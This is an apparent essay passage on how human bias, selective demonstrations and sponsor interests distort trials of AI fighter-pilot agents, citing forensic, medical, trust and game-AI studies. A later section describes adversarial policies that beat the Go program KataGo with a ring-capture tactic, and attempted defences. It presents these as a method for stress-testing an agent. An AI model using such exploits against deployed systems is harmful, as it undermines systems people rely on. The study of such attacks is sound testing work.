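Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the tests used to assess sexual offenders, in exchange for paid work afterwards. The researchers then gave 108 of them the same four case files, but led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard measures of risk.

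Experts who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they worked for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the same offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without bias. The effect was much larger on the more subjective of the two measures, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. All the experts had just attended the same workshop, so shared training did not prevent the bias.

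Real cases show a similar gap. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes trials in which prosecution experts gave offenders an average of about 24 on a checklist of psychopathic traits, while defence experts gave the same people about 18. But lawyers choose their experts, and *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that data from real cases can't show whether the job changed the experts' views or the lawyers picked people who already held them. The experiment removes this doubt because the researchers assigned the sides. In a combat trial, a programme manager could choose a test pilot known to be enthusiastic about AI, and working with the team could then make that pilot more enthusiastic.

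Interest can also affect how experts report a score. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, from Palo Alto University, describes a survey of 109 evaluators by Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues. Evaluators who usually worked for the defence preferred to present results in ways that made the offender's risk look as low as possible. A company that announces 27 successful intercepts without giving the number of attempts makes the same kind of choice, whatever its reason.

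Asking evaluators whether they are biased does little to help. After the experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to bias. Public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that experts in this field also tend to believe willpower and introspection can correct bias.

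The result transfers only partly to air combat. Judging from a file how dangerous a person is leaves more room for opinion than judging whether one aircraft had another in its sights. Courts also encourage experts to think in terms of sides, which a test range may not. But the experts had only a short consulting job at stake, while a scorer at a company that makes AI agents may be risking a career. In court, the opposing side can also hire its own expert and expose the gap between their judgements, whereas usually nobody scores an AI agent's trial on behalf of the human pilot.

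### What a sponsor's money buys

Studies of drug-company funding reflect a wider set of influences, because a sponsor can affect a study's design, conduct and publication as well as the assessors' judgement. The largest is a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It brought together 75 studies, which had compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results were similar to those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version, based on 48 studies, found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a product worked, more likely to conclude that it was beneficial, and less likely to find harms.

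More recent figures suggest that the sponsor's degree of control affects the results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with at least some industry funding. When industry was the only funder, 92% of the results favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% when other funders contributed. The odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high with industry funding alone (1.5 to 5.4).

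A high success rate does not prove bias. A company may pay the whole cost of a trial only when earlier tests have made it confident in the product, in which case its products would do better even in fair trials. An aircraft maker that demonstrates only its best AI agent would have a high success rate for the same reason. The 2013 study of assessors is a narrower test of whether money affects judgement. Unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits by 0.28 standard deviations in industry-funded trials and by 0.13 in the others, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

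Early research may even show the opposite pattern. In animal studies of statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), 47% of industry-sponsored studies had favourable results, compared with 72% of the others, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. The sample was small, and chance could explain the gap. But a plausible explanation is that companies lose money if overly optimistic early results lead them to fund expensive human trials. The same reasoning suggests that a manufacturer has good reason to assess its AI agent honestly during development, while it can still fix problems, and less reason to be frank in the trial that decides a sale.

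The sponsorship studies are therefore a poor measure of how biased a scorer's judgement is. They are more useful to someone reading a manufacturer's announcement who can't tell which of these influences shaped it.

### Deferring to the machine

An evaluator who gains nothing from the machine's success may also get a result wrong because he trusts the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated system, and algorithm aversion is the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. Either can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner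 in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simplified military task. Participants looked at a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, the researchers then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, described it as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

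People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the AI. They did so at an estimated peak rate of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that an evaluator who has had a short briefing on an AI agent may trust it more than one who knows nothing about it or one who knows it well. People also changed their answer more often when the task was harder.

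Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. But cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. The researchers found that both groups kept their own answer against correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, although some participants may simply have been confident in their answer.

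The cadets did respond to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the testing was sound. But if a lenient trial gives an AI agent a good reputation, careful officers may defer to it in the next trial because they believe the first result. Their favourable scores will then look like independent confirmation.

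These experiments are the closest to air combat in subject but not in conditions. Participants identified pictures, with no aircraft to fly and nothing to gain from the AI's success. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar, so training may not explain the whole difference. The experiments also measured only the mistake of acting on bad advice. They could not measure failing to act because the machine gave no warning, which is the mistake a safety pilot is most likely to make.

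### Deferring to a commander

Suppose the software marks a doubtful missile shot as a kill, and two scorers accept it. The first believes the software is usually right. The second thinks the call is wrong, but his commander has told Congress that the programme is going well. Their score sheets are identical, although only the first scorer shows automation bias. Learning more about the software's faults might change the first scorer's mind, but it would do little to change the second's score, because he already thinks the call is wrong.

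Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction, writing that when standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than it deserves, senior decisions are at fault, not the individual operator. They suggest that experiments on teams could test this, but their own experiment had no commander. The cadets' resistance to bad advice from a machine is therefore not evidence that they would resist a general, especially since military training also teaches obedience.

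Direct measurements from military units are hard to find, and the known cases are only suggestive. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the 2003 Patriot accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings, so the crews deferred to the system at least partly out of organisational habit. In the DarkStar programme, managers overrode their testers' concerns, but this doesn't show that testers changed their judgement to please a superior.

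The forensic experiment is probably the best available guide, because it shows that experienced professionals can shift a score once they believe they know whom they are working for. The effect could be stronger in a squadron, where the person who wants the result may also decide the evaluator's next posting, or weaker, because test pilots' own safety depends on candid reports. An experiment could separate this effect from trust in the machine by varying whether scorers know their commander's view while keeping the software and recordings the same.

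### Three judgements in a combat trial

The best-supported pattern across these studies is that bias grows with the room for interpretation. In the 2012 review, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. In the 2013 review, the exaggeration was 0.29 standard deviations for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.04 for the others. Neither difference was statistically reliable, and MetaBLIND found no clear pattern, but the forensic experiment also found more bias where there was more room for interpretation. The evidence on personal stakes is less consistent. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no link between an assessor's involvement in a trial and the size of the bias, but with so few trials they could easily have missed one.

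Judging whether a shot would have killed should be least vulnerable to bias, provided that instruments recorded the positions of both aircraft. Suppose an AI agent takes 100 shots, computers settle 90 of them, and a scorer has to decide the other ten. If five of the ten should count as kills, a scorer who awards all ten raises the agent's hit rate by five percentage points. That could change the result of a close match, but it could not make a poor agent look good. The weapon model is a bigger risk because it affects every simulated shot. An engineer who knows that the AI agent tends to shoot from longer range than the human also knows that a longer-ranged missile would help the agent.

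Judging whether a manoeuvre was safe is harder. Instruments can show whether two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, but DARPA's statement that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight depends partly on how someone interpreted those norms. Sponsored drug studies tend to find fewer harms, which is a reason to check such statements carefully. A safety pilot has to make the judgement in seconds. Trust in the agent or loyalty to the programme could make him wait too long to take over, while concern for his own life could make him take over too soon. None of the experiments measured anything similar, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

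The judgement most open to bias is whether the AI agent was a good wingman, because no physical measurement can check it and the pilot who gives the rating normally knows that he flew with a machine. The nearest medical equivalent is a patient's report of his own symptoms. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, such reports exaggerated a treatment's effect by 0.56 standard deviations when patients knew what they had received. Patients who hope to recover may be more suggestible than pilots, so this figure is only a rough guide.

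Asking more pilots would not correct the ratings if they all shared an expectation. Suppose ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, and knowing that the wingman is an AI adds 0.56 points to each. With 20 pilots, the random error in the average is about 0.22 points (1/√20), but the average is still 0.56 points too high. With 100 pilots, the random error falls to 0.1 points, so the inflated average looks more trustworthy. Pilots who resented the AI could lower its ratings just as consistently.

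## How do demonstrations sway the people who watch them?

Many of the people who will pay for AI-piloted aircraft or fly beside them only watch the trials. A demonstration can make them trust an AI agent more than the evidence warrants, because they mostly see successes and seldom learn what the organisers left out. Raising trust is still a legitimate aim, since pilots who distrust a reliable machine won't use it, but an audience's confidence doesn't measure how good the machine is.

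### A contest staged to persuade

Persuasion was part of Air Combat Evolution's plan. DARPA says the programme will "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust in combat autonomy. Increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it, because calibrating means matching trust to how reliable a system is, which sometimes requires lowering trust.

After AlphaDogfight, Colonel Javorsek told Aviation Week that he would count the match a success if it had convinced "even a couple of pilots" that the agent seemed intelligent and creative. As a test of the agent, this would be very easy to pass. Suppose 100 pilots watch a poor agent, and each has only a 5% chance of being impressed. The chance that at least two are impressed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹, or about 96%. But Javorsek called it a first step towards trust, and the organisers also asked technical questions that could have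 had disappointing answers, such as whether an algorithm could learn to dogfight at all.

The laboratory that ran and evaluated the contest also turned it into a show. DeMay and colleagues explain that they modelled it on e-sports, partly to attract companies that did not usually work for the Pentagon. Experts commented from a studio called the Control Zone, styled after the sports programme SportsCenter. The laboratory made a logo and a promotional video, and both it and DARPA issued press releases before and during the event. On the last day, the broadcast included team videos and interviews, and DARPA's acting director spoke about the event's impact before the human pilot fought.

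Christopher DeMay, the lead writer of the laboratory's account, was also one of the commentators, according to Aviation Week, so one of the organisers helped explain the fights to the audience. His fellow commentator, Justin Mock, did caution viewers that the AI worked "in this limited area, this specific scenario". Sue Halpern quoted him in a report for The New Yorker, which *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In* (Low, 2022) reposted.

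Halpern put the live audience at about 5,000, and the video had more than 440,000 views by the time the laboratory published its account. The account described the results as one way to build people's confidence in their future automated counterparts. That may well be true, but the view count doesn't show how many viewers remembered Mock's caveat and how many remembered only the score.

### The secretary's ride

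Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, was a much more powerful observer. Before he flew in the X-62A, he said that three efforts together "convinced me that we were ready to make a commitment" to uncrewed fighters: Air Combat Evolution, an Air Force programme called Skyborg, and Boeing's work with Australia on the Ghost Bat drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force planned to spend $5.8 billion on the uncrewed fighters over five years.

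In April 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told senators at a budget hearing that he would ride in an AI-flown F-16 and hoped neither he nor the safety pilot would need to fly it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall Will Fly on Autonomously-Piloted F-16 for a Sneak Peek*. Before the ride, Kohler reported that Kendall had called the 2023 dogfights "a transformational moment".

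The flight took place on 2 May at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with Kendall in the front seat and the safety pilot behind him. The jet flew at more than 550 miles per hour, subjected him to 5 g and came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force’s leader for a historic ride* (2024). Hatch and Kozaitis report in an official Air Force account, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, that neither man touched the controls during several runs against the other aircraft.

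Kendall climbed out grinning after an hour. He told reporters he had seen enough to trust the still-learning agent to decide whether to launch weapons in war, though he also said humans would always oversee the use of weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had come partly to publicly express confidence in AI's role in air combat.

Kendall was more measured six days later, at a conference in Washington. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are 'Roughly an Even Fight'* reports that three versions of the agent had flown against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience in about 10 to 12 situations. Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" and said the agent was not yet ready to deploy. He thought it would have done better against a less experienced pilot.

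His description is less flattering than the Associated Press's statement that some versions were already beating human pilots, and it is the closest thing to a public score for the X-62A. If "roughly even" means that the agents won six of 12 fights, the exact 95% confidence interval for their win rate is 21% to 79%. Each version would have flown only about four times, and a version that won two of its four fights could have a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

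### What a passenger can learn in an hour

A passenger can feel whether the aircraft flies smoothly, see how close it comes to the other jet, and notice whether the safety pilot reaches for the controls. Kendall, an aerospace engineer, could probably learn more from the ride than most politicians could. It would also have exposed an agent that regularly lost control or flew dangerously.

A passenger could learn almost nothing about rare failures from one ride. Suppose a good agent gets through 99.9% of rides without a serious fault, and a bad one gets through 98%. A fault once in 50 flights would be alarming in a fighter, but the bad agent would still usually give its passenger an uneventful trip. Someone who thought the two kinds equally likely before an uneventful ride should be only 50.5% sure afterwards that the agent was good (0.999 / (0.999 + 0.98)). The ride may feel far more convincing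 than that.

The ride was even weaker evidence about whether the agent could decide when to launch weapons. Kendall said that the agent could simulate attacks with short-range missiles or the gun, so he may have seen it aim well. In a war, though, someone has to work out whether an aircraft is hostile or, for example, an airliner before firing at it. The flight didn't test this, because everyone knew which F-16 was the opponent.

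As secretary, Kendall could ask for briefings and the classified record, so he did not have to rely on the ride alone. His willingness to get in the jet showed everyone else that a well-informed person considered it safe enough. This is evidence of safety, but it is limited because a safety pilot sat behind him.

Kendall was also a long-standing supporter of the technology. He had written a classified book for DARPA in which he repeatedly described automation as the future of war, and he said after the flight that it had "reinforced my belief" in the progress of autonomous aircraft. Near the end of his term, he regarded the uncrewed fighters as part of his legacy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall Sees Progress on CCA Drones as His Legacy*. This doesn't make his judgement wrong, but he had committed to the technology before the ride, so the flight probably did more to strengthen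 and advertise his view than to form it.

The companies involved had reason to welcome the publicity from Kendall's ride. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, supplied the agent for the ride, a direct descendant of the one that won AlphaDogfight. Lockheed Martin said in *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024) that it had joined the Test Pilot School and others in hosting Kendall. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes the contracts it has since awarded for the first uncrewed fighters and, separately, for the software to fly them. The ride can't have had much influence on those contracts, because the Air Force was already planning to buy the aircraft.

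### Measuring whether a pilot trusts the machine

DARPA also paid researchers to measure trust directly. Much of this work took place at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, under the engineering professor Tom Schnell. Years earlier, when a car company asked him to find out how much people enjoyed driving its vehicles, he attached sensors to drivers' faces to detect smiles and frowns.

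Schnell wanted real flights because, as he told Halpern, "Everyone's a hero in the sim." For the combat programme, his laboratory put sensors in the cockpits of two-seat L-29 jet trainers to record pilots' physical responses. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the sensors gave researchers "clues" to whether a pilot trusted the AI. The agent didn't need to be connected to the flight controls, because a safety pilot could carry out its commands by hand. Meanwhile, the pilot under study felt the manoeuvres and worked on another task, such as directing other aircraft.

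The researchers tracked where the pilot looked, since a pilot who keeps checking on the agent may not trust it. They recorded whether he took over from the agent, which they called "paddling off", and monitored signs of stress and mental effort. They also asked him at intervals to rate his trust. Each measure is ambiguous. A pilot may look outside out of habit, and his heart may race from g-forces. A pilot who leaves the agent alone may trust it, or he may be too busy to notice what it is doing.

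Halpern watched two simulator sessions in 2021. In the first, an Air National Guard pilot played a simple battle game while the AI appeared to fly his aircraft. Without telling him, the researchers had scripted some fights to go well and others to put him in danger. He took over at least once when he was in no immediate danger. He said he wanted to find out where his limits with the AI were.

The graduate student who had helped design the experiment told the pilot that he was "the perfect example of someone we'd need to influence". The student said that the AI had been performing acceptably and that the pilot hadn't let it do its job. But a pilot who doesn't yet know what an agent can do has good reason to be cautious. The remark also shows how easily a study of trust can become an effort to increase it.

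The second session used three of the programme's actual AI agents. When a researcher asked a veteran pilot to rate his trust every minute or so, the pilot almost always rated it high. But at the debrief he complained that the agent had kept circling with its opponent when he would have taken a risk to gain a better position. He said that in a real fight he would have run out of fuel or another enemy would have shot him down. He may have trusted the agent not to crash while doubting that it could win, and a single rating could not separate these two judgments.

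In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) then tested the measurements in live flight, with nine pilots and nine combat scenarios. Each pilot managed a wider mission while monitoring an agent in a dogfight. The team compared three possible signs of trust with the pilots' own ratings: takeovers, the share of attention pilots gave to checking the agent, and mental workload. They left for future work whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

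*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later experiment that tried to improve how pilots divided their attention, using a system designed to direct it. Pilots did combat tasks during live manoeuvres, with and without the system, while an agent appeared to control the jet. With the system, their trust and task performance rose and their mental workload fell. Air Combat Evolution paid for part of the work.

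These three changes don't establish that the pilots' trust was better calibrated, though the designers of such a system would hope for all of them. Pilots who watched the agent less would have more time for their other tasks and feel less burdened, whether or not the agent needed watching. The most useful additional measurement would be how quickly they noticed the agent's mistakes. If they noticed them at least as fast with the system as without it, the extra trust would be much easier to defend.

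### Why a run of successes is not enough

Glenn Taylor, a scientist at SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of the trust research, set out a simple test in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022). It comes from the researchers Okamura and Yamada and uses three probabilities: the chance that the agent succeeds at a task (P_auto), the chance that the pilot would succeed by flying himself (P_man), and the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance (P_trust). The pilot over-trusts the agent if

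P_trust > P_man > P_auto

and under-trusts it if

P_trust < P_man < P_auto.

Trusting an agent too little can do more harm than trusting it too much. Suppose a pilot would win 60% of a certain kind of fight. If he hands over the controls because he thinks the agent would win 80%, but it wins only 50%, he gives up ten wins in every 100 fights. If he refuses to use an agent that would win 80% because he thinks it would win only 40%, he gives up 20.

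The test measures only whether the pilot chooses the better flyer. If an agent wins 80% of the time and he believes it wins 95%, he still makes the right choice, but he may stop watching it when he should be ready to take over.

A demonstration that includes only successes can raise P_trust whatever the value of P_auto. Suppose one agent wins 90% of its fights and another wins 40%. Each fights ten times, and the organisers show an audience three of its wins. The better agent will almost certainly have three wins to show, and the worse one will have them about 83% of the time, so the audience will usually see three wins whichever agent it is watching.

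Suppose a good agent wins 90% of its fights, a bad one wins 40%, and the organisers show three wins picked from ten fights. A viewer who thinks the agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and takes the three wins for a fair sample, will calculate a likelihood ratio of (0.9/0.4)³, or 11.4, and be 92% sure that he has seen the good agent. If he knows how the organisers chose the clips, the ratio is only 1/0.83, or 1.2, because a bad agent has an 83% chance of winning at least three fights in ten. He should then be just 55% sure. The clips persuade the first viewer strongly but give him little information. If the organisers had shown all ten fights, a bad agent's losses would usually have revealed that it was bad.

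Researchers can avoid this by making some of the machines fail. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots monitored four simulated drones in each of six scenarios. Four of the scenarios included an unreliable drone, and the pilots had to spot its errors as well as choose a drone for a strike.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested 28 people, half of them military pilots, who sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four drones against enemy air defences. For each signal, a tablet showed the system's confidence score that it came from a real target and not a decoy. These scores were accurate in some missions and misleading in others. Participants could check the drones' individual sensor readings, and after they attacked or dismissed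 a target, they received a report on whether they had been right.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as often as they liked, and the scale blinked if they left it alone for 45 seconds. Scielzo and Lin found that the ratings were a useful indicator of trust. Much of the physical data was lost because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors. A design like this can reveal whether trust falls when the machine performs worse, which researchers can't learn from an audience that sees only victories.

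### The case for building trust

The programme's defenders reply persuasively that a sound AI agent is useless if pilots won't let it fly, and that nobody can assume they will. Ryan Hefron, who took over Air Combat Evolution from Javorsek, told Halpern that persuading pilots to hand over the controls was probably "the paramount challenge". Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, said that a pilot who didn't trust the AI would always be watching it and thinking he had to take over. He would then have no attention left for directing the battle, and the main reason for giving him an AI agent is to free him to do that.

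The F-16's automatic ground-collision system takes the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. During testing it sometimes pulled up for no reason, and test pilots remained wary of it for years, although by early 2022 it had saved at least 11 lives. Their caution made sense while the system was giving false alarms, but once engineers had improved it, pilots who still refused to rely on it were taking a needless risk. Showing these pilots that the system now worked would have brought their trust closer to its actual reliability.

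Too little trust can also spoil a trial. If a safety pilot takes over whenever he feels uneasy, the record will contain few examples of how the agent handles difficult moments.

The trust researchers wanted pilots' trust to match the AI's ability, not simply to increase. In Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* (2021), SoarTech scientist Lauren Reinerman-Jones said the aim was to use autonomy "the right amount at the right time". According to the article, the pilot should take over if the AI does something wrong and leave it in control when it is better at the task. Taylor went further and wrote that calibration must sometimes mean telling the user to trust the system less.

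His team tried to do this with a display in the pilot's headset. It showed the agent's estimate of whether it was attacking or defending, its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a warning of hard turns to come. Pilots found the attacking-or-defending display useful. The chance of winning was difficult to calculate, and a display that always predicted victory would only promote the agent. Taylor noted that the estimate had to be reliable to be useful.

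Over-trust can also kill, and *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* attributes the Patriot missile's friendly-fire accidents to it. So the case for building trust holds only if the system is already known to be sound. People selling an unsound agent can make the same case, and may sincerely believe it.

### One set of flights, two accounts

The Have Remy project gives some idea of whether one event can both persuade people and measure performance. In 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin to train AI agents to dodge missiles. That autumn, at least five agents flew the X-62A against simulated missiles over about six flights.

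Lockheed Martin made the flights public in February 2026. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) quotes OJ Sanchez, head of the company's Skunk Works division. He said that a missile warning came in and the aircraft responded in a way that would "keep the pilot alive". He presented the exercise as part of getting people comfortable with AI, which he said takes trust.

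People who took part told Aerospace America that a run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded its safety limits, and that escape was impossible in some scenarios. They said the agents mostly flew as expected but sometimes manoeuvred in ways that a fighter pilot did not recognise as normal missile evasion. Once, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down in order to turn left, which left the crew floating out of their seats.

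The participants wanted to know whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations would behave properly in a real aircraft, and they agreed that the method had worked. For that purpose, the odd turn was useful data, and a hit was not necessarily a failure. Neither account gives the proportion of escapable missiles the agents evaded, so readers still can't judge how good the agents were.

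Have Remy suggests that one set of flights can both test a system and persuade an audience, if the engineers record everything and don't choose which runs to fly or count by how persuasive they are. The two purposes diverged in how people described the flights. Sanchez described a successful escape, while the participants also described the hits and surprises. Someone who heard only Sanchez's account would have more reason to feel confident and less idea of when to be careful.

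Organisers could also test the demonstration itself. They could show one group of pilots a full set of fights by a strong agent and another group the same number of fights by a deliberately weakened one, without telling either group which it was watching. Each pilot would then estimate how often the agent would win its next fights. If both groups gave similar estimates, the demonstration would be persuading people without helping them tell a good agent from a bad one.

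## What test design keeps people from handing the machine a win?

People can hand an AI agent a win at many points, from choosing the starting positions to scoring the last shot, so no single rule can prevent it. A two-part trial can guard against most of the risk. In one part, the human opponents don't know whether a person or the agent is flying the other aircraft, so they fight as they normally would and the results measure the agent's ordinary strength. In the other, they know that they face the agent, have time to study it and gain something by beating it, which can reveal a weakness that an enemy could use.

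### Paying people to beat the machine

An opponent has less reason to hold back if he gains by winning. In January 2017, four poker professionals played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program built at Carnegie Mellon University. They would split $200,000 based on how well each of them did, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* describes the money as a reward "designed to elicit their best play". Two of the professionals had helped to beat an earlier program, Claudico, as Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) recounts. Every night the four went over the day's hands, looking for a weakness, but they never found a strategy that won consistently, and they finished more than $1.7 million down in play money.

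Because these experts spent almost three weeks trying to win, their defeat is much better evidence than Banger's five quick losses. But Carnegie Mellon University later explained that Libratus used its opponents' play during the match to fix potential weaknesses in its strategy, so the result doesn't show whether the experts could have beaten a version that stayed the same. In a combat trial, the engineers should not change the agent's software until the fights are over, or should report each version's results separately. Otherwise an opponent may spend a week finding a weakness that an update removes overnight.

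A small prize would do little to motivate a pilot who expects a better posting if the machine wins, and in the 2019 robot experiment the size of the prize had no detectable effect. Choosing opponents whose unit and next posting don't depend on the programme would probably help more.

The US Air Force's aggressor pilots could take this role. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Aggressors* describes them as expert in American and adversary tactics. They would need clear orders to win instead of teach.

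### What strong players missed in KataGo

Free play lets the opponent use any tactic that the safety rules allow, so a designer can't protect the agent by forbidding the tactics it handles badly. Live trials may not fully allow this yet. In 2025, Search listed non-cooperative adversaries among the things that the X-62A's set-up did not yet include. But free play helps only if the opponent can find the tactics that the agent handles badly, and the history of a Go program suggests that skill alone may not be enough to find them.

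Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a program released in 2019, plays it far better than any human, and enthusiasts and professionals had practiced with it for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's neural network to predict its moves.

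The researchers' first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to end the game early, in positions where the computer rules gave KataGo no credit for territory that still contained enemy stones. This adversary won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from ending games this way and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captured it.

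The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which was running at a setting stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only partly. Even with ten million search steps per move, which could take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

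The adversary played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. Strong players had missed the weakness it exploited because good play against other opponents doesn't involve this strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

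KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and the original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries defeated all of them. For one defence, the team trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine alternating rounds. A new adversary still beat the resulting program in 81% of games, though it did worse when KataGo searched longer. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

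None of this proves that a combat agent has a similar weakness. The researchers had a copy of KataGo to practise against, and an enemy might never obtain a copy of the combat agent. But Pelrine needed only records of games, and an enemy could collect recordings of fights. If hundreds of aircraft ran the same software, a tactic that beat one could work against the rest.

### Why a determined search is worth more than a winning streak

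Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent has a fatal weakness, and that an opponent who isn't looking for it would find it by chance in 1% of fights. An agent without the weakness would win every fight. If the agent wins 50 in a row, the chance that it has the weakness falls only to 38%, because an agent with it would still have a 61% chance of winning all 50 (0.99⁵⁰).

Suppose that a skilled pilot studies the agent for a month and has an 80% chance of finding such a weakness if it exists. If he finds nothing, the chance that it exists falls to 17% (0.2/1.2). A search that finds nothing is more reassuring than 50 wins, and if he does find a weakness, the engineers will know what to fix.

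The calculation depends heavily on the 80% figure, which would be far lower for a pilot who didn't want to win or had only an afternoon. Organisers could check it by planting a known weakness in another version of the agent and seeing whether the pilot finds it. They should also ask for a log of the tactics he tried, because a pilot who makes no effort will also report no weaknesses.

### When the reward produces the wrong kind of win

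People who gain by winning will use whatever the rules allow, as KataGo's first adversary did. In a fighter trial, they might lure the agent below the hard deck, as Banger seems to have tried, or across the edge of the test range. Some of these tricks would be useless in a war, where neither boundary exists. Others might reveal a real fault, such as a poor estimate of how much height the aircraft needs to pull out of a dive.

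The organisers should keep results caused by the artificial limits of the test range and label them. Suppose the agent wins 28 of 40 fights, and five of its 12 losses come from crossing the range boundary. Its win rate is 70% with those five fights and 80% without them, and readers should see both figures. The organisers also need to agree before the trial on which kinds of result to label this way. If they decide afterwards, people can classify each loss to suit the outcome they want, whether they favour the machine or oppose it.

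### AlphaStar's anonymous games

In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat two professionals 5-0 each at the strategy video game StarCraft II. The conditions favoured it, much as they favoured Falco in 2020. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this early version did not have to view the map through a limited camera, as human players must, and could act more often than later versions. It also played only one of the game's three races, on a single map, and one of the professionals was not playing his usual race. The other professional later beat a prototype that had to use a camera.

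For the next test, DeepMind hid the program among ordinary players. In *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, the game's maker, Blizzard Entertainment, invited players in Europe to opt in to playing AlphaStar without being told which games were against it. According to the notice, DeepMind wanted to see how the program did against people's usual mix of strategies. Wins and losses affected the players' ratings as normal, so they had their ordinary reason to try. AlphaStar did not learn from these games.

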